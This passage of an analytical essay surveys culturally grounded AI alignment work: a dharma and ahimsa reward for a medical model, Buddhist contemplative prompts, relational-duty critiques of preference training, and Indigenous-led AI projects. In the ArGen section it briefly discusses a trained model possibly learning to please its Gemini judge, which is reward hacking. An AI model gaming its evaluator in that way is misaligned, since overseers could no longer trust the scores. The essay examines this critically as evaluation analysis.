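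The model wrote six answers to each question, and Gemini scored them. Group relative policy optimisation then made the model more likely to write answers like the higher-scoring ones in each group of six and less likely to write answers like the lower-scoring ones. Training also penalised the model for moving too far from a reference version of itself, so that it wouldn't lose its general abilities.

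Madan named two of the three scores after Hindu principles. Ahimsa, or non-harm, covers medical safety. Dharma covers duty, and Helpfulness covers clarity, completeness, relevance and empathy. The reward combines them:

R = P_scope × (0.4 × Dharma + 0.3 × Ahimsa + 0.3 × Helpfulness) + P_sev

P_scope is a multiplier that falls from 1 towards 0 as an answer strays from medicine. P_sev is a further penalty of −0.5 for a minor violation and −1 for a major one.

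Suppose an answer scores 1.0 for Dharma, 0.9 for Ahimsa and 0.6 for Helpfulness. The weighted sum is 0.40 + 0.27 + 0.18 = 0.85, and an answer that stays within medicine keeps all of it. If the scores stay the same, a moderate breach of scope multiplies the reward by 0.5 when the question is on the edge of medicine, such as one about health insurance, and by 0.3 when it is purely clinical. This leaves 0.425 or 0.255, before the severity penalty. A severe breach reduces the reward to 0 before that penalty. A judge would probably also give an answer that strays outside medicine a lower Dharma score.

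Madan calls Ahimsa, or avoiding harm, the paramount principle, but the paper gives two conflicting sets of weights. One gives the largest weight to Ahimsa, and the other gives it to Dharma, treated here as staying on the subject. Only the second set reproduces the published totals, so the model was rewarded more for staying on the subject than for avoiding harm.

The Ahimsa score also includes an oddly lenient multiplier, which compares how strongly the answer urges the patient to see a professional with how urgent the case is. If someone describes an emergency and the answer doesn't recommend seeing a professional, the multiplier is 1 − 0.5 × 2/3, or about 0.67. Gemini should also mark such an answer down for danger, but the rule written specifically for this mistake removes only a third of the score.

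Madan tested the model on 100 difficult medical scenarios, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the main judge because it had played no part in the training. The first two columns are Claude's scores:

| Score | Before training | After training | Change according to Claude | Change according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dharma | 0.564 | 0.964 | +70.9% | +79.1% |
| Ahimsa | 0.772 | 0.812 | +5.2% | +19.5% |
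| Helpfulness | 0.595 | 0.551 | −7.4% | +7.8% |
| Combined | 0.636 | 0.795 | +25.0% | +34.5% |

The paper's headline figure of 70.9 per cent reflects a real change in behaviour, since answers that strayed from medicine fell from 34 per cent to 4 per cent. But the change was narrow. The combined score rose by 0.159, and Dharma's weighted contribution was 0.160, while a small improvement in safety and a small loss in helpfulness roughly cancelled out. Gemini's ratings improved more than Claude's on every measure, perhaps because the model had learned to produce answers that Gemini rates highly. Madan reported the best of 15 saved versions, which slightly overstates the result, though a median version still scored 0.783.

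### What "dharma" came to mean

In one test, a patient asked about a persistent cough and a phone plan. The original model gave financial advice. The trained model discussed the cough and politely declined to discuss the phone plan, which is the behavior the Dharma score rewards. The judge sorts answers into four classes, from core medicine to matters clearly outside it, such as finance, law, software and politics. Madan could have called the score "staying on topic" without changing any of the numbers. He says the same method could make a financial assistant follow disclosure rules.

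The name has some justification. The *Bhagavad Gītā*, one of his sources, advises people to do their own duty imperfectly rather than somebody else's well, and a medical assistant that doesn't advise on phone plans arguably follows that advice. The reward also takes some account of context, since the expected referral varies with urgency.

In Varshney's example, a doctor's duty depends on who the patient is and how the truth would affect them. The ArGen reward doesn't account for the patient's family or standing, or for any relationship between patient and adviser, and the Dharma score counts both a comforting lie and a blunt truth as medicine. Someone might well prefer a chatbot that never lies to patients, but a designer who builds one has chosen a common duty over a particular one, and Varshney turned to dharma because of its particular duties.

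Madan also argues that explicit rules make the system easier to audit, because anyone can read them. But in his own comparison, the rules seem to have contributed little to the training. Training with Gemini's scores but without the rule penalties reached 0.771, against 0.783 for the full method, while the penalties alone reached 0.737. Reading the rules would not tell an auditor why Gemini scored one answer as more dutiful than another.

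He acknowledges most of the limits. He grew up with these traditions in India but has no academic training in them, and he presents the work as one person's interpretation and a proof of concept. He thinks the principles for a real deployment should come from a formal, collaborative process. He also says the model may have learned to react to keywords without acquiring any concept of duty.

### Buddhist principles as formulas and clauses

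Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, want more than good behaviour under a set of rules. They expect external controls to fail once AI becomes more capable than the people overseeing it, and look for a way of seeing the world that would lead an AI to behave well of its own accord. The team includes meditation researchers, neuroscientists and a scholar of religion. It takes four principles from Buddhism and proposes several ways to build each one in:

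| Principle | Meaning | In the mathematics | As a clause in a constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emptiness | Beliefs and goals are provisional and have no fixed essence | Give earlier beliefs less weight | No view or goal has absolute status |
| Non-duality | The line between self and other is a construction | Model the agent and its surroundings together | There is no fundamental separation between agent and other |
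| Mindfulness | Continuous awareness of one's own mental processes | Add layers that monitor and adjust the layers beneath | Pause, check, correct, then proceed |
| Boundless care | Concern for all beings without favourites | Give signs of others' distress more weight | Treat others' suffering as a sign of your own misalignment |

The mathematics comes from active inference, a theory in which a brain or machine keeps a model of the world, and revises its beliefs and acts so as to reduce the mismatch with what it observes. A quantity called free energy measures the mismatch. The version for emptiness is:

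F = ∫ q(s) log [ q(s) / ( p(o|s) p(s)^α ) ] ds

Here s is a possible state of the world, p(s) is the probability the system assigned to it before the new observation o, and q(s) is the probability it assigns afterwards. p(o|s) is the probability of observing o in that state. The q(s) that minimizes F is proportional to p(o|s) × p(s)^α, so α controls how much the earlier probability counts.

Suppose an AI is 90 per cent sure that its goal is harmless. Someone then raises an objection that has a probability of 0.2 if the goal is harmless and 0.6 if it is harmful. With α at 1, as in ordinary probability theory, the AI is still 75 per cent sure. With α at 0.5 it is 50 per cent sure, and with α at 0 it ignores its old belief and is only 25 per cent sure. Laukkonen and colleagues want α to be low so that no single goal can take over.

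A low α would weaken good beliefs as well as bad ones. An AI that was 90 per cent sure a stranger asking for a password was a fraud would become easier to persuade otherwise. Laukkonen and colleagues rely on boundless care to keep a system with weaker beliefs directed at reducing suffering, but a system can reduce a mismatch by changing what it expects instead of changing the world. If it came to expect people to suffer, it would have less mismatch to remove, unless its designers also fixed what it should regard as a normal state for people. The researchers present the formulas as illustrations and did not test them in a working system.

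The second route is a constitution, which the team calls a "wisdom charter", with clauses like those in the table. A separate program would check the model's final answers against it. Under one suggested clause, the model would treat every directive as a guideline that depends on context. This is faithful to emptiness, since exempting the charter itself would treat it as having a fixed essence. But it would also help a manipulative user, who could argue that a directive doesn't apply to their case. A third route would reward a model for reasoning steps that show the four qualities, such as noticing a rigid assumption and dropping it. This depends on distinguishing a model that has changed its reasoning from one that only says it has.

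### Would a plain request to reflect do as well?

For their pilot, Laukkonen and colleagues used prompts instead of further training. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 requests from AILuminate, a safety test made up of potentially harmful requests. The model answered each one plainly and then with each of six contemplative prompts. GPT-4o also judged the answers, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Prompt | Average score | Gain over plain request |
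|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 59.42 | – |
| Emptiness | 64.65 | 5.23 |
| Prior relaxation | 68.86 | 9.44 |
| Mindfulness | 69.38 | 9.96 |
| Non-duality | 71.26 | 11.84 |
| Boundless care | 71.63 | 12.21 |
| All four principles combined | 74.71 | 15.29 |

All the gains except the one for emptiness were statistically significant. The combined prompt's gain was nearly one standard deviation, which is large.

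It is less clear that the answers became safer. The judge's instructions gave 20 per cent of the score to harmfulness and 40 per cent to wisdom, empathy and constructive guidance combined, and told the judge to look for more than a simple refusal. When a student asked for help with cheating on a test, the plain model safely declined in one short sentence. The prompt for boundless care produced sympathy, study tips and a suggestion to talk to the teacher. Most people would prefer the second answer because it is kinder, though it is no safer. A rise of about 38 points in the three humane criteria could account for the whole 15-point gain with no change in harm. Another example does show a difference in harm, because the plain model gave some advice on attacking a person's character, while the contemplative one proposed an open, respectful conversation.

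The pilot had no prompt that asked for reflection and nothing else. "Prior relaxation" comes nearest. It first asks the model to list its biases, the possible harms, the ethical considerations and the limits of its knowledge, and then to answer with these in mind. Most of this could come from any course in critical thinking, although the second step repeats a sentence about beliefs having no fixed essence. It produced about 60 per cent of the combined prompt's gain. The remaining difference is 5.85 points, and by the test the team used, two averages would have to differ by roughly 6.4 points to count as significantly different. (A test that compared the answers request by request might detect a smaller difference.)

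The pilot doesn't rule out that a plain request to reflect would do nearly as well. A better comparison would add a prompt of the same length that asked for careful, kind answers without Buddhist ideas, and a different judge that scored harm separately. If the non-Buddhist prompt did as well, Buddhist thought might still be a good source of ideas for prompts, but there would be little reason to say the model had taken on a Buddhist outlook.

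A later version of the paper, titled *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence*, reports that contemplative prompts increased cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. Telling a model that self and other are not separate comes close to telling it to cooperate. Phelps and Russell (2025), in *The machine psychology of cooperation*, tested GPT models in the prisoner's dilemma and other economic games, using direct prompts for altruism, cooperation, competitiveness and selfishness. Comparing the contemplative prompts with direct prompts like these would show whether the Buddhist wording adds anything.

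### Confucian, Daoist, Islamic and Ubuntu proposals

Madan sketches two more systems that his method could produce. In a Confucian tutor, *ren* (benevolence) would become a reward for patience and encouragement, and *li* (propriety) would become rules for interacting with pupils of different ages. An Ubuntu system for moderating online discussion would reward contributions to consensus and solidarity, which risks penalizing dissent. In Wole Talabi's story, the minister who wanted the cabinet to argue about the war would have scored badly on consensus. Amugongo and colleagues gave individual dignity more weight in their account of Ubuntu, and they had the community decide what the system was for instead of turning harmony into a score.

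*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests that some of these traditions may fit reward-based training better than the Western theories engineers usually choose from. It cites *wu-wei*, the Daoist ideal of acting without forcing, as a reason to reward low-impact, reversible actions that still achieve the goal. This is close to a specification, since a tester could ask an agent to free up space on a computer and check whether it archives old files or deletes them. The paper also draws on Persian and Islamic ethics for dispositions such as truthfulness, generosity and restraint, and raises the question of which should become lasting traits of a trained system. It warns that communities understand public benefit, justice and dignity differently. Neither these suggestions nor Madan's two sketches come with a trained system or results.

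Work on Western theories suggests what such training might achieve. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on a narrow set of examples about harassment to adopt either a consequentialist outlook, which judges acts by their results, or a deontological one, which starts from duties. Given a general statement that some duties hold whatever the consequences, a consequentialist model replied that it depended on whether keeping the duty led to the best outcome overall, while a deontological model replied that people must honour their duties even at personal cost. A little training on one subject can therefore affect a model's answers about ethics in general, which is encouraging for anyone with only a few examples from a tradition.

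But a model's statements about duty are weak evidence of how it would act. One answer that counted as agreement contained a promise to carry out assigned duties "faithfully and without question". Most moral philosophers, including deontologists, would find such unquestioning obedience worrying in a soldier.

### If duties are not preferences

Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, argue that current frameworks for governing AI treat every encounter between a person and an AI system as tool use, and so ignore the obligations that arise from their relationship. They draw on feminist and posthumanist philosophy and on novels such as Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, rather than on Indigenous or Asian thought, but their argument is directly relevant to relationality. It also suggests an objection to training on rewards derived from people's preferences, because a duty owed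 within a relationship may not be a preference.

A restricted song illustrates the objection. Suppose a developer shows a thousand people two answers to a request for the lyrics, one that gives them and one that refers the user to the song's guardians. If seven hundred prefer the first answer, a model trained on these choices learns to give the lyrics. But the raters have no authority over the duty to ask the guardians, which would remain even if all thousand preferred the lyrics. Only the guardians can release someone from it. Unlike a preference, which other preferences can outweigh, a duty is owed to someone in particular, and a person who breaks it for a good reason may still owe an apology.

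Pasandi and Pasandi take their own cases from companion chatbots. The company behind one, Replika, changed its chatbots' personalities without users' agreement, and a later study found that this had harmed users' mental health. On a relational view, the company had encouraged people to form a bond and so owed them some care in how it treated that bond. On a preference-based view, it had failed to satisfy customers who preferred the old version. The choice of view affects design, because a company that only served preferences might make the chatbot as hard to leave as possible, since lonely users may want exactly that.

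A defender of training can reply that a reward doesn't have to measure preferences. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes replacing them with "thick models of value". For the song, a richer representation might record who owes what to whom, under which conditions, and who can grant a release. A designer could then give a reward of zero to any answer that ignored the guardians, however many raters liked it. ArGen already does this for severe breaches of scope, so no amount of helpfulness can make up for one.

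This answers the objection about where the score comes from, but it doesn't fully answer the one about trade-offs, because training raises the average reward over many answers. Using the ArGen figures again, suppose a cautious model always scores 0.85 and never commits a severe breach, while a bolder one scores 0.90 on 99 answers out of 100 and −1 on the hundredth, where it commits a severe breach. The bolder model averages 0.881, so training favours it. Raising the penalty to −5 lowers its average to 0.841, so training would then favour the cautious model. But a model that committed a breach only once in a thousand answers would still average 0.894. The designer meant to prohibit severe breaches, but higher scores on other answers can still outweigh the penalty.

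A better reply is that a duty learned through praise or reward can still be a duty. Children learn to keep promises partly through praise and blame, but we don't conclude that a promise is only a preference for praise. A model could likewise learn from rewards to refer people to the guardians, and do so reliably enough to be useful. To catch the rare breach, the developer could add a check outside the model that blocks any restricted lyrics it writes.

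The approach in that reply secures reliable behaviour, which is valuable. But the model can't negotiate with the guardians or make amends to them after a breach, so those duties stay with the developer. Pasandi and Pasandi propose relational impact assessments for AI systems and include a sample one for a companion chatbot already in use. Such an assessment could have prompted Replika's makers, before they changed the chatbots, to consider what they owed their users.

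## What has been built from Indigenous knowledge from the start?

Madan's medical assistant was already a working language model when he trained it to follow dharma. People who start before a model exists can question more, including what counts as intelligence, which words programmers type, and where the metal in the hardware comes from. Indigenous knowledge may then change the system's mathematics (what the computer calculates), only its interface (what users see and touch), or only the process (who takes part and what they do before and after the system is built).

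### Intelligence as something one machine has

The most ambitious attempt is Abundant Intelligences, an Indigenous-led research programme that grew out of the 2019 workshops in Hawaiʻi. In *Abundant intelligences*, Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez (2024) argue that AI research's main problem is its epistemology rather than its ethics. In their account, engineers assume that a user is an individual who puts personal well-being first, that culture is a by-product, and that text can be separated from its context. A developer can correct a biased answer without changing any of these assumptions.

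Lewis and colleagues mainly criticize AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's well-known definition of intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in many environments. They welcome the attention to environments but object that the definition starts with a self-contained agent and treats intelligence as a property of that agent. In their view, an agent enters a web of relationships that already exists, and a community decides which actions count as intelligent.

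Lewis and colleagues also object to the history of Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. It drew on a 1994 statement by Linda Gottfredson, which also made claims about average IQ differences between racial groups. Gottfredson had sent the statement to 131 researchers, of whom 52 signed and 48 explicitly refused. Lewis and colleagues conclude that Legg and Hutter's idea of intelligence relies heavily on a racial hierarchy. This goes too far, because the definition doesn't rank human groups, and it can be useful whatever the motives of someone who influenced it.

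The objection about relationships doesn't depend on this history. The definition leaves the goals open, as its defenders could point out, so an agent's goal might be to look after a river, and the "agent" might be a whole village. But the definition doesn't help a designer choose the goal.

### What designing for abundance would change

Lewis and colleagues propose abundance as a guide to that choice. They use the word to mean regeneration (leaving more for future generations than we take), generosity towards other beings in the same place, and reciprocity with them. In Concordia University's *A new research program led by Concordia is Indigenizing artificial intelligence*, Lewis contrasts abundance with a "scarcity mindset".

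An invented example shows how designers could build abundance into a program's mathematics. Suppose a farm can use an intensive method that yields 10 tonnes in the first year and 3 per cent less each year after that, or a gentler one that yields 8 tonnes every year. Over ten years the intensive method produces about 88 tonnes and the gentler one 80, so a program that plans ten years ahead recommends the intensive method. The gentler method's total yield overtakes it in the seventeenth year, so a program that planned for grandchildren would recommend the gentler method from the same data. But any engineer could set a longer horizon without Indigenous knowledge, and the total still counts only what people take from the soil.

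The programme's team in Hawaiʻi plans tools that advise people about land by combining soil science with Hawaiian knowledge of how landscapes are connected. It also plans a display that shows both kinds of information together. Existing AI tools for farming focus on productivity, according to Lewis and colleagues. The project developed from the idea of ʻĀIna, Arista's respelling of AI after the Hawaiian word for land.

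### Pods, phases and money

The programme calls such teams pods. Each works from a research laboratory and brings knowledge holders, language keepers and artists together with scientists and engineers. By 2024 there were four, with at least two more planned. Besides the Hawaiian pod, one in Canada works with Blackfoot and Haudenosaunee stories, one in New Zealand holds long discussions at marae with support from Te Hiku Media, and one in New York State studies Lakota art and dreams. In The Eastern Door's *Making space for Indigenous AI*, Lewis said the teams work locally because researchers find it easy to promise collaboration with a community and then not do it.

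The pods' method has six phases, which can overlap:

| Phase | What a pod does |
|---|---|
| Understand | Listens to the community and builds trust |
| Imagine | Uses art and workshops to find places where its knowledge and computing might meet |
| Formalize | Puts concepts and relationships into a form that a machine can read |
| Develop | Makes datasets, models and algorithms from them |
| Implement | Tests prototypes with knowledge holders and revises them |
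| Integrate | Brings the technology into community life |

The third phase looks the hardest. Lewis and colleagues say that Indigenous knowledge keeps the complexity of lived experience and is often held in songs, dances and stories, while a machine-readable form has to leave things out. They acknowledge that the gap may be too wide to bridge, or that the results may not change AI research as they hope.

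The Abundant Intelligences programme has a Canadian research grant of almost C$23 million. Its published timetable runs from March 2023 to February 2029 and lists 48 researchers and collaborators at 13 universities and research institutes and 8 community organisations. It puts most of the work on technical problems in the last two years, from March 2027.

By late 2026, the programme has therefore produced mainly an argument, a method and a network of people. Lewis told The Eastern Door that the team had spent most of a year on "plumbing", meaning hiring staff, writing policies and setting up infrastructure. The New Zealand group lists a public event on language, knowledge and power in November 2024, according to Te Whare Wānanga o Awanuiārangi, a Māori university. The programme has since collated three years of work in a midterm report, according to the news aggregator Ground News. It also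 co-organised the July 2026 gathering at Mila, where people presented Landlens and other local systems, but those systems came out of Mila's own training course.

### Hua Kiʻi, an app with Hawaiian words

Older and smaller projects better show what building from Indigenous knowledge involves. The makers of Hua Kiʻi had about a week at the Honolulu residency in 2019. *Hua* can mean a word or a fruit, and *kiʻi* an image or to pick. The name compares the Hawaiian language to ripe fruit that will go to waste if nobody picks it.

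A user opens a web page on a phone and photographs an object. The photo goes to MobileNet, a small image-recognition model already trained on COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs. MobileNet recognises up to 90 kinds of object and returns an English label, such as "fire hydrant". The app looks up this label in a table and displays the Hawaiian word next to it.

The table of Hawaiian translations took the most care. A program searched an online Hawaiian dictionary for the 90 labels, and then Arista and the illustrator Isaac ʻIkaʻaka Nāhuewai corrected the results and filled the gaps. They found no Hawaiian word for "ski". They couldn't agree on "backpack", so they asked on social media and learned that people from Maui and Hawaiʻi island preferred one set of terms and people from Oʻahu and Kauaʻi preferred another.

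None of this changed the mathematics. MobileNet would have produced the same labels for an app in German, so the Hawaiian words had to fit English categories. In the position paper that Lewis edited, the team calls the result "an English AI app with a veneer of Hawaiian". For example, the model might label an *ʻapu*, half a coconut shell used as a vessel, as a cup or a bowl, and the table would then return a more general word. Kalo, the plant at the centre of Arista's account of kinship, isn't among the 90 kinds of object.

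The team did change the interface, using icons so that learners would not have to read or type English. Checking the words also made the process different from an ordinary translation app's. Changing the mathematics would have required training a model on the team's own photographs, sorted into categories that Hawaiian speakers had chosen. The team wanted to do this but didn't have the images.

A planned feature was to let users vote for the words they preferred, and the votes would affect the percentage of certainty that the app displays. This could have confused the question of whether an object is a backpack with the question of what people on Maui call one.

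### Cree#, a language of rivers and winters

Archer Pechawis had hoped for programming languages grounded in Cree thought. Jon Corbett, a Nehiyaw-Métis (Plains Cree and Métis) artist and programmer, has been making one since 2014, when he tried unsuccessfully to use Cree words in existing programming languages. The software displayed Cree's syllabic characters as empty boxes.

*Programming with Cree# and Ancestral Code* (Corbett, 2023) describes Cree#, a programming language in which the programmer adds instructions to the written text of a story. Running the instructions produces moving images of that story. Cree# uses Roman letters, and a companion form called âcimow uses syllabics.

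Corbett first tried to translate ordinary programming terms, but Cree had no equivalent for most of them. A better method came from Kari Noe, who also illustrated Cordes's gift for an AI. Noe had worked with a team adapting the programming language C# to Hawaiian. An "if" instruction makes a program choose between branches, and the team replaced it with the Hawaiian word for a river, which can divide and join up again. Corbett looked for similar images in Cree life:

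| In Cree# | Meaning | What the computer does |
|---|---|---|
| *miyâhkasike* | To smudge (cleanse with the smoke of sweetgrass or sage) | Clears the screen and old data before the program starts |
| *sîpiy* | River | Begins a choice between branches |
| *sîpîsis* | Creek | Follows one branch |
| *âniskôsîpiy* | Rejoin the river | Returns to the main program |
| *pipon* | Winter | Runs a group of lines once, in random order |
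| *waniyaw* | At random | Runs an action at random intervals |
| *-osis* (word ending) | Small | Reduces a number by one |

In one example, the program checks what is in a berry bag. If it finds blueberries, it follows one creek, adds a raspberry and stops. If it finds a raspberry, it follows another creek, adds blueberries and rejoins the river. A C# program could do the same, so the river affects how a programmer reads and thinks about the code without affecting the calculation.

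In Cree#, Corbett uses the word "winter" for a loop, a group of instructions that a program can repeat. Cree speakers count a person's age in winters, since surviving one was an achievement. The lines inside a winter run in random order, whereas in most programming languages the lines inside a loop run in the order written. If the lines make Wîsahkecâhk, a trickster and teacher in Cree stories, walk, hop and speak, the computer picks one of six possible orders. Corbett wanted programmers to give up some control, as people must with nature, and wanted each run to differ as each telling of a story does.

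C# can shuffle instructions too, but the programmer has to add code for it, so Cree# changes the default more than it changes what a computer can do. Shuffling would be a bad default for accounts, because the order of steps can change the result. If a program starts with 5, doubling it and then adding 10 gives 20, but adding first gives 30. A programmer who needs a fixed order leaves out the winter.

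Corbett had made a similar choice in a program that drew family portraits in digital beads. The first version placed every row from left to right, jumping back at the end of each one. Corbett rewrote it so that alternate rows ran in opposite directions, like beads on one unbroken thread. The finished portrait could look the same either way, but to Corbett the continuous thread has its own meaning, and the first version, though more efficient, had broken it.

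The interface includes a keyboard that arranges syllabics in a star, as Cree teachers often do. Corbett reports that language learners found it easier than a standard layout, but gives no figures. In August 2023 Corbett was still describing what the Cree toolkit would include (Simon Fraser University, 2023), so it was unfinished then. Cree# is a programming language rather than an AI system. Someone could presumably write a neural network in it, but the network would still multiply the same grids of numbers as one written in any other language.

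### Kite's computer, from willow to waste

Suzanne Kite begins with the machine itself. Kite's procedure, written with Corey Stover and Melita Stover Janis and with notes by Scott Benesiinaabandan, goes through the building of a Lakota sweat lodge and finds a counterpart in computing for each step. These are the main ones:

| Step | For a sweat lodge | For a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Apprenticeship | Tend the fire at someone else's lodge first | Study with experts in computing, ethics and mining |
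| Need | Establish that the community needs a place for prayer or healing | Explain why anyone needs this machine |
| Those affected | Include stones, plants, animals, people and spirits | Include the raw materials, the places they come from, and everyone who makes, moves or uses the parts |
| Materials | Offer tobacco when taking each of the sixteen willows | Pay fair wages, repair the land and look for alternatives to new materials |
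| Construction | Pray each time two poles cross | Arrange the circuits for their symbolism as well as their function |
| Announcement | Hold a feast | Name the machine and explain to those affected what it is and why it exists |
| Death | Reuse the parts, burn them or return them to the earth | Design for repair and reuse, and stay responsible for the remains |

Kite then extends the method from hardware to a whole AI system, with eight "streams" that include data collection, software and governance. Each stream comes with eleven questions (88 in total), from who the relevant elders are to how the thing should end.

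Almost everything here concerns process, but it could affect the mathematics indirectly. Kite wants research into devices that contain no new material. A team limited to reused chips would have less computing power and might have to choose a smaller model. An inspector could check this requirement against purchase records. It's much harder to judge when the builders have offered the earth enough in return. Kite's answer includes fair wages and restored land, but Kite describes the offerings in a sweat lodge as signs of a continuing relationship.

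Corey Stover recalls the Lakota principle of looking seven generations ahead, and says that people must sometimes look elsewhere rather than destroy a whole family of willows. A chip factory has no obvious equivalent of going to another stand of trees. The procedure therefore allows for postponing the machine until somebody finds a better material, an option engineers seldom consider once a project is funded.

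Kite now works at the Wíhaŋble S'a Center at Bard College, the New York pod of Abundant Intelligences. The pod uses performance, sound and visual art to develop protocols for wearable AI devices. It studies Lakota geometric symbols and song-making, and how AI tools and a dreaming person might create something together. Lewis and colleagues describe these as research aims and don't explain what the tools would compute. A small model trained on one community's symbols would suit Kite's procedure better than one that needed a new data centre.

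### Niiwin, a database without ready-made boxes

Animikii's data platform, Niiwin, comes closest of the newer systems to changing what a computer can work out. Animikii's founder, Jeff Ward, told BetaKit in 2026 that the company had recently agreed to a pilot partnership with the Sandy Bay Ojibway First Nation in Manitoba, where he comes from.

Niiwin is a relational database, which stores information in tables and records the links between them. Communities design the tables on a web page, without writing code. If a community credits each story to its place and to the people who passed it on, as the Hawaiian librarian described, the database could find all the stories from one valley or trace one story back through a family.

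Ward similarly asks whether beaded moccasins belong to the person who made them or to a wider collective. Using a form with a single box for the owner's name decides the question before anyone has discussed it.

Niiwin uses ordinary database methods and isn't an AI model, but the tables are chosen before any model is trained on them. If a community's records don't include who passed on a story, a model trained on those records can't reliably learn who did.

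### A writing tool that withholds teachings

wâsikan kisewâtisiwin, whose name means "kind electricity" in Cree, also has Indigenous leadership, but its makers chose fairly conventional technology. Its founder, Shani Gwin, is a Métis entrepreneur in Edmonton. In a government communications job she was one of the only Indigenous people on her team, and she often had to check other people's writing about Indigenous peoples, as CityNews' *‘Create change:’ Why these Indigenous entrepreneurs are leaning into AI* (2026) recounts. She wanted software to take over some of this work.

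The original plan was for a text classifier that would hide racist comments on social media until a person felt able to review them. A text classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, then estimates how likely a new sentence is to belong to a category such as "harmful". The Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) describes the early data collection in *pipikwan pêhtâkwan* (2023). Amii's Ayman Qroon judged the plan technically feasible, but the data it needed was too expensive for a small company. The project stopped until ChatGPT arrived.

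The prototype had two parts by May 2025, when a writer for the Edmonton magazine Edify tried it. A browser extension underlined the sentence "You cannot be First Nations and Métis", flagged it as a possible misunderstanding, and suggested a more accurate version. A separate language model prompted the user for the context of a remark before assessing it. After pronouncing the tool's name correctly, the writer joked about being "practically a native speaker", which the model labelled unconscious bias.

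Indigenous elders and community members helped build and train the model, so they influenced its parameters, though the way it learns is standard. They had more influence on the development process. A circle of First Nations, Métis and Inuit elders advised holding a ceremony to ask the ancestors for direction. Gwin says the answer was to keep teaching the model, but slowly, cautiously and with elders. The company seeks permission for the material in its dataset instead of gathering whatever is online.

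The tool's refusal to pass on traditional teachings is the most distinctive part of its design. Elder Theresa Strawberry, who named the tool, recalled that outsiders had once used knowledge of ceremonies to call them evil. Policy Options (2026) adds that Métis knowledge carries responsibilities, which an AI system can't respect if it has no authentic way of interpreting that knowledge. The surest way to keep a model from repeating the teachings is to leave them out of its training data. However, if the company used another firm's general model for the dialogue, that model might already have learned some teachings from the web.

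Withholding also changes the interface. According to CTV News' *Edmonton-based Indigenous AI project selected to participate in MIT program*, Gwin planned for the tool to ask questions as well as make corrections. If a writer quoted an elder's teaching, it might ask whether they had checked that nation's protocols for passing it on. In MIT Solve's *wâsikan kisewâtisiwin*, the company also says the tool will send users to Indigenous people for cultural information. This seems to return some of the work Gwin wanted to spare them, but people have good reason to let a tool repeat that someone can have both First Nations and Métis ancestry while still deciding for themselves whether to share a teaching.

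### Does it matter how many people use them?

The most conventional of these systems, wâsikan kisewâtisiwin, has the clearest route to many users. The telecommunications company Telus became the first to test it in 2026, with thousands of employees using it, according to iPhone in Canada's *Telus Becomes First Beta Tester for New Indigenous AI Writing Tool* (2026). Telus hosts it on a supercomputer in Quebec that keeps the data in Canada, as Taproot Edmonton's *TELUS to beta-test Indigenous-powered AI tool* (2026) reports. By contrast, Hua Kiʻi was a proof of concept, Cree# was unfinished in 2023, and Kite's text only proposes a computer. A sceptic could say that Indigenous knowledge has so far changed art and prototypes but not the AI that most people use.

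One reply is that these makers weren't trying to reach millions of people. Corbett's bead program had to work well for one family's portraits, and the keyboard would be worthwhile if it helped a few classrooms of Cree learners. Scale can even do harm. Suppose the writing tool flagged one in every hundred harmless sentences. If 5,000 employees each wrote 20 such sentences a day, it would make 1,000 mistaken corrections daily, all apparently with the elders' approval.

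The reply works for Corbett's portraits, but not everyone here can give it. Gwin told CityNews that she wants change "at a scale that we couldn't do at a human pace", although she would walk away if Indigenous communities disliked the tool. Abundant Intelligences aims to guide the development of AI in general, and in *Indigenous-Led AI*, a page from the Canadian research funding agency SSHRC, Lewis speaks of a chance to "affect the trajectory". If developers elsewhere never use the programme's ideas, it will have missed one of its goals, however much the pods help their communities.

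Lewis and colleagues argue that the experiment is worthwhile even if it only reveals the limits of combining Indigenous knowledge with computing. To find those limits, the pods will need tests they could fail. The Hawaiian soil project could provide one. Growers could get advice for the same land from its tool and a conventional one, then follow each tool's advice on neighbouring fields for several years. If the advice never differed, Hawaiian knowledge would have changed the display but not the recommendations. If it did differ, the growers could judge from the soil and the harvests which advice was better.

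## What is lost in translation, and how can the loss be detected?

Growers could compare two soil tools by their harvests, but there is no comparable measure for a system that gives advice about culture. *'No accountability, no checks and balances, no responsibility'* (Carlson and Worrell, 2026) describes Relational Futures, a project that asked Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people about such a system. The project combined an online survey of 36 people with yarning circles of 22, according to The Living Library. Most of it concerned the AI that people already use or encounter in everyday life. But the researchers also showed participants an AI-generated picture of an older Indigenous man in high-tech gear and asked whether an "AI Elder" could be useful, for example to someone reconnecting with their culture. They asked people to imagine AI built around care, cultural knowledge and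 responsibility to community instead of speed and efficiency.

### An Elder nobody can hold to account

Participants bluntly asked who the AI Elder would speak for, who it would answer to, and how it could have any real relationship with a community. Carlson and Worrell's article gives no numbers for this question, so it is unclear whether anybody liked the idea. The picture may have made the reaction stronger, because presenting a machine as an old man seems to claim a standing for it that presenting it as a search tool wouldn't.

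Carlson and Worrell explain that people trust Elders because of their relationships, responsibilities and accountability over time, as well as for what they know. If an Elder gives a young man bad advice about a family dispute, his aunts can complain, and the Elder may lose some of their respect. A machine that stored everything the Elder knows would have no respect to lose, and adding more recordings wouldn't change that. The company behind it might have to answer to a court or to its customers, but that relationship differs from the one between the Elder and the aunts.

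A more modest system would avoid this objection. Elders could run a reference tool themselves and take responsibility for what it tells people. Authority would stay with them, and nobody would need to call the tool an Elder. One participant said that cultural authority "must always sit with mob, not technology" ("mob" is Aboriginal English for one's own people). The project's report, Macquarie University's *Relational Futures* (2026), recommends clear limits on AI in care and relationships, with people remaining accountable.

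*Been briefed* (Bledsoe, 2026) reports that participants used AI a great deal, though with mixed confidence, and hoped it could improve access to services and support the revival of languages. Their worries included "false relationality", in which a machine replaces relationships that carry mutual duties. One participant's biggest concern was that Indigenous people would be left behind. A general dislike of technology therefore can't explain the response to the AI Elder, which makes that response more informative.

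### Four things that can go missing

The AI Elder lacks a human Elder's authority. It could repeat an Elder's rule word for word, but the rule was binding because of who gave it and to whom.

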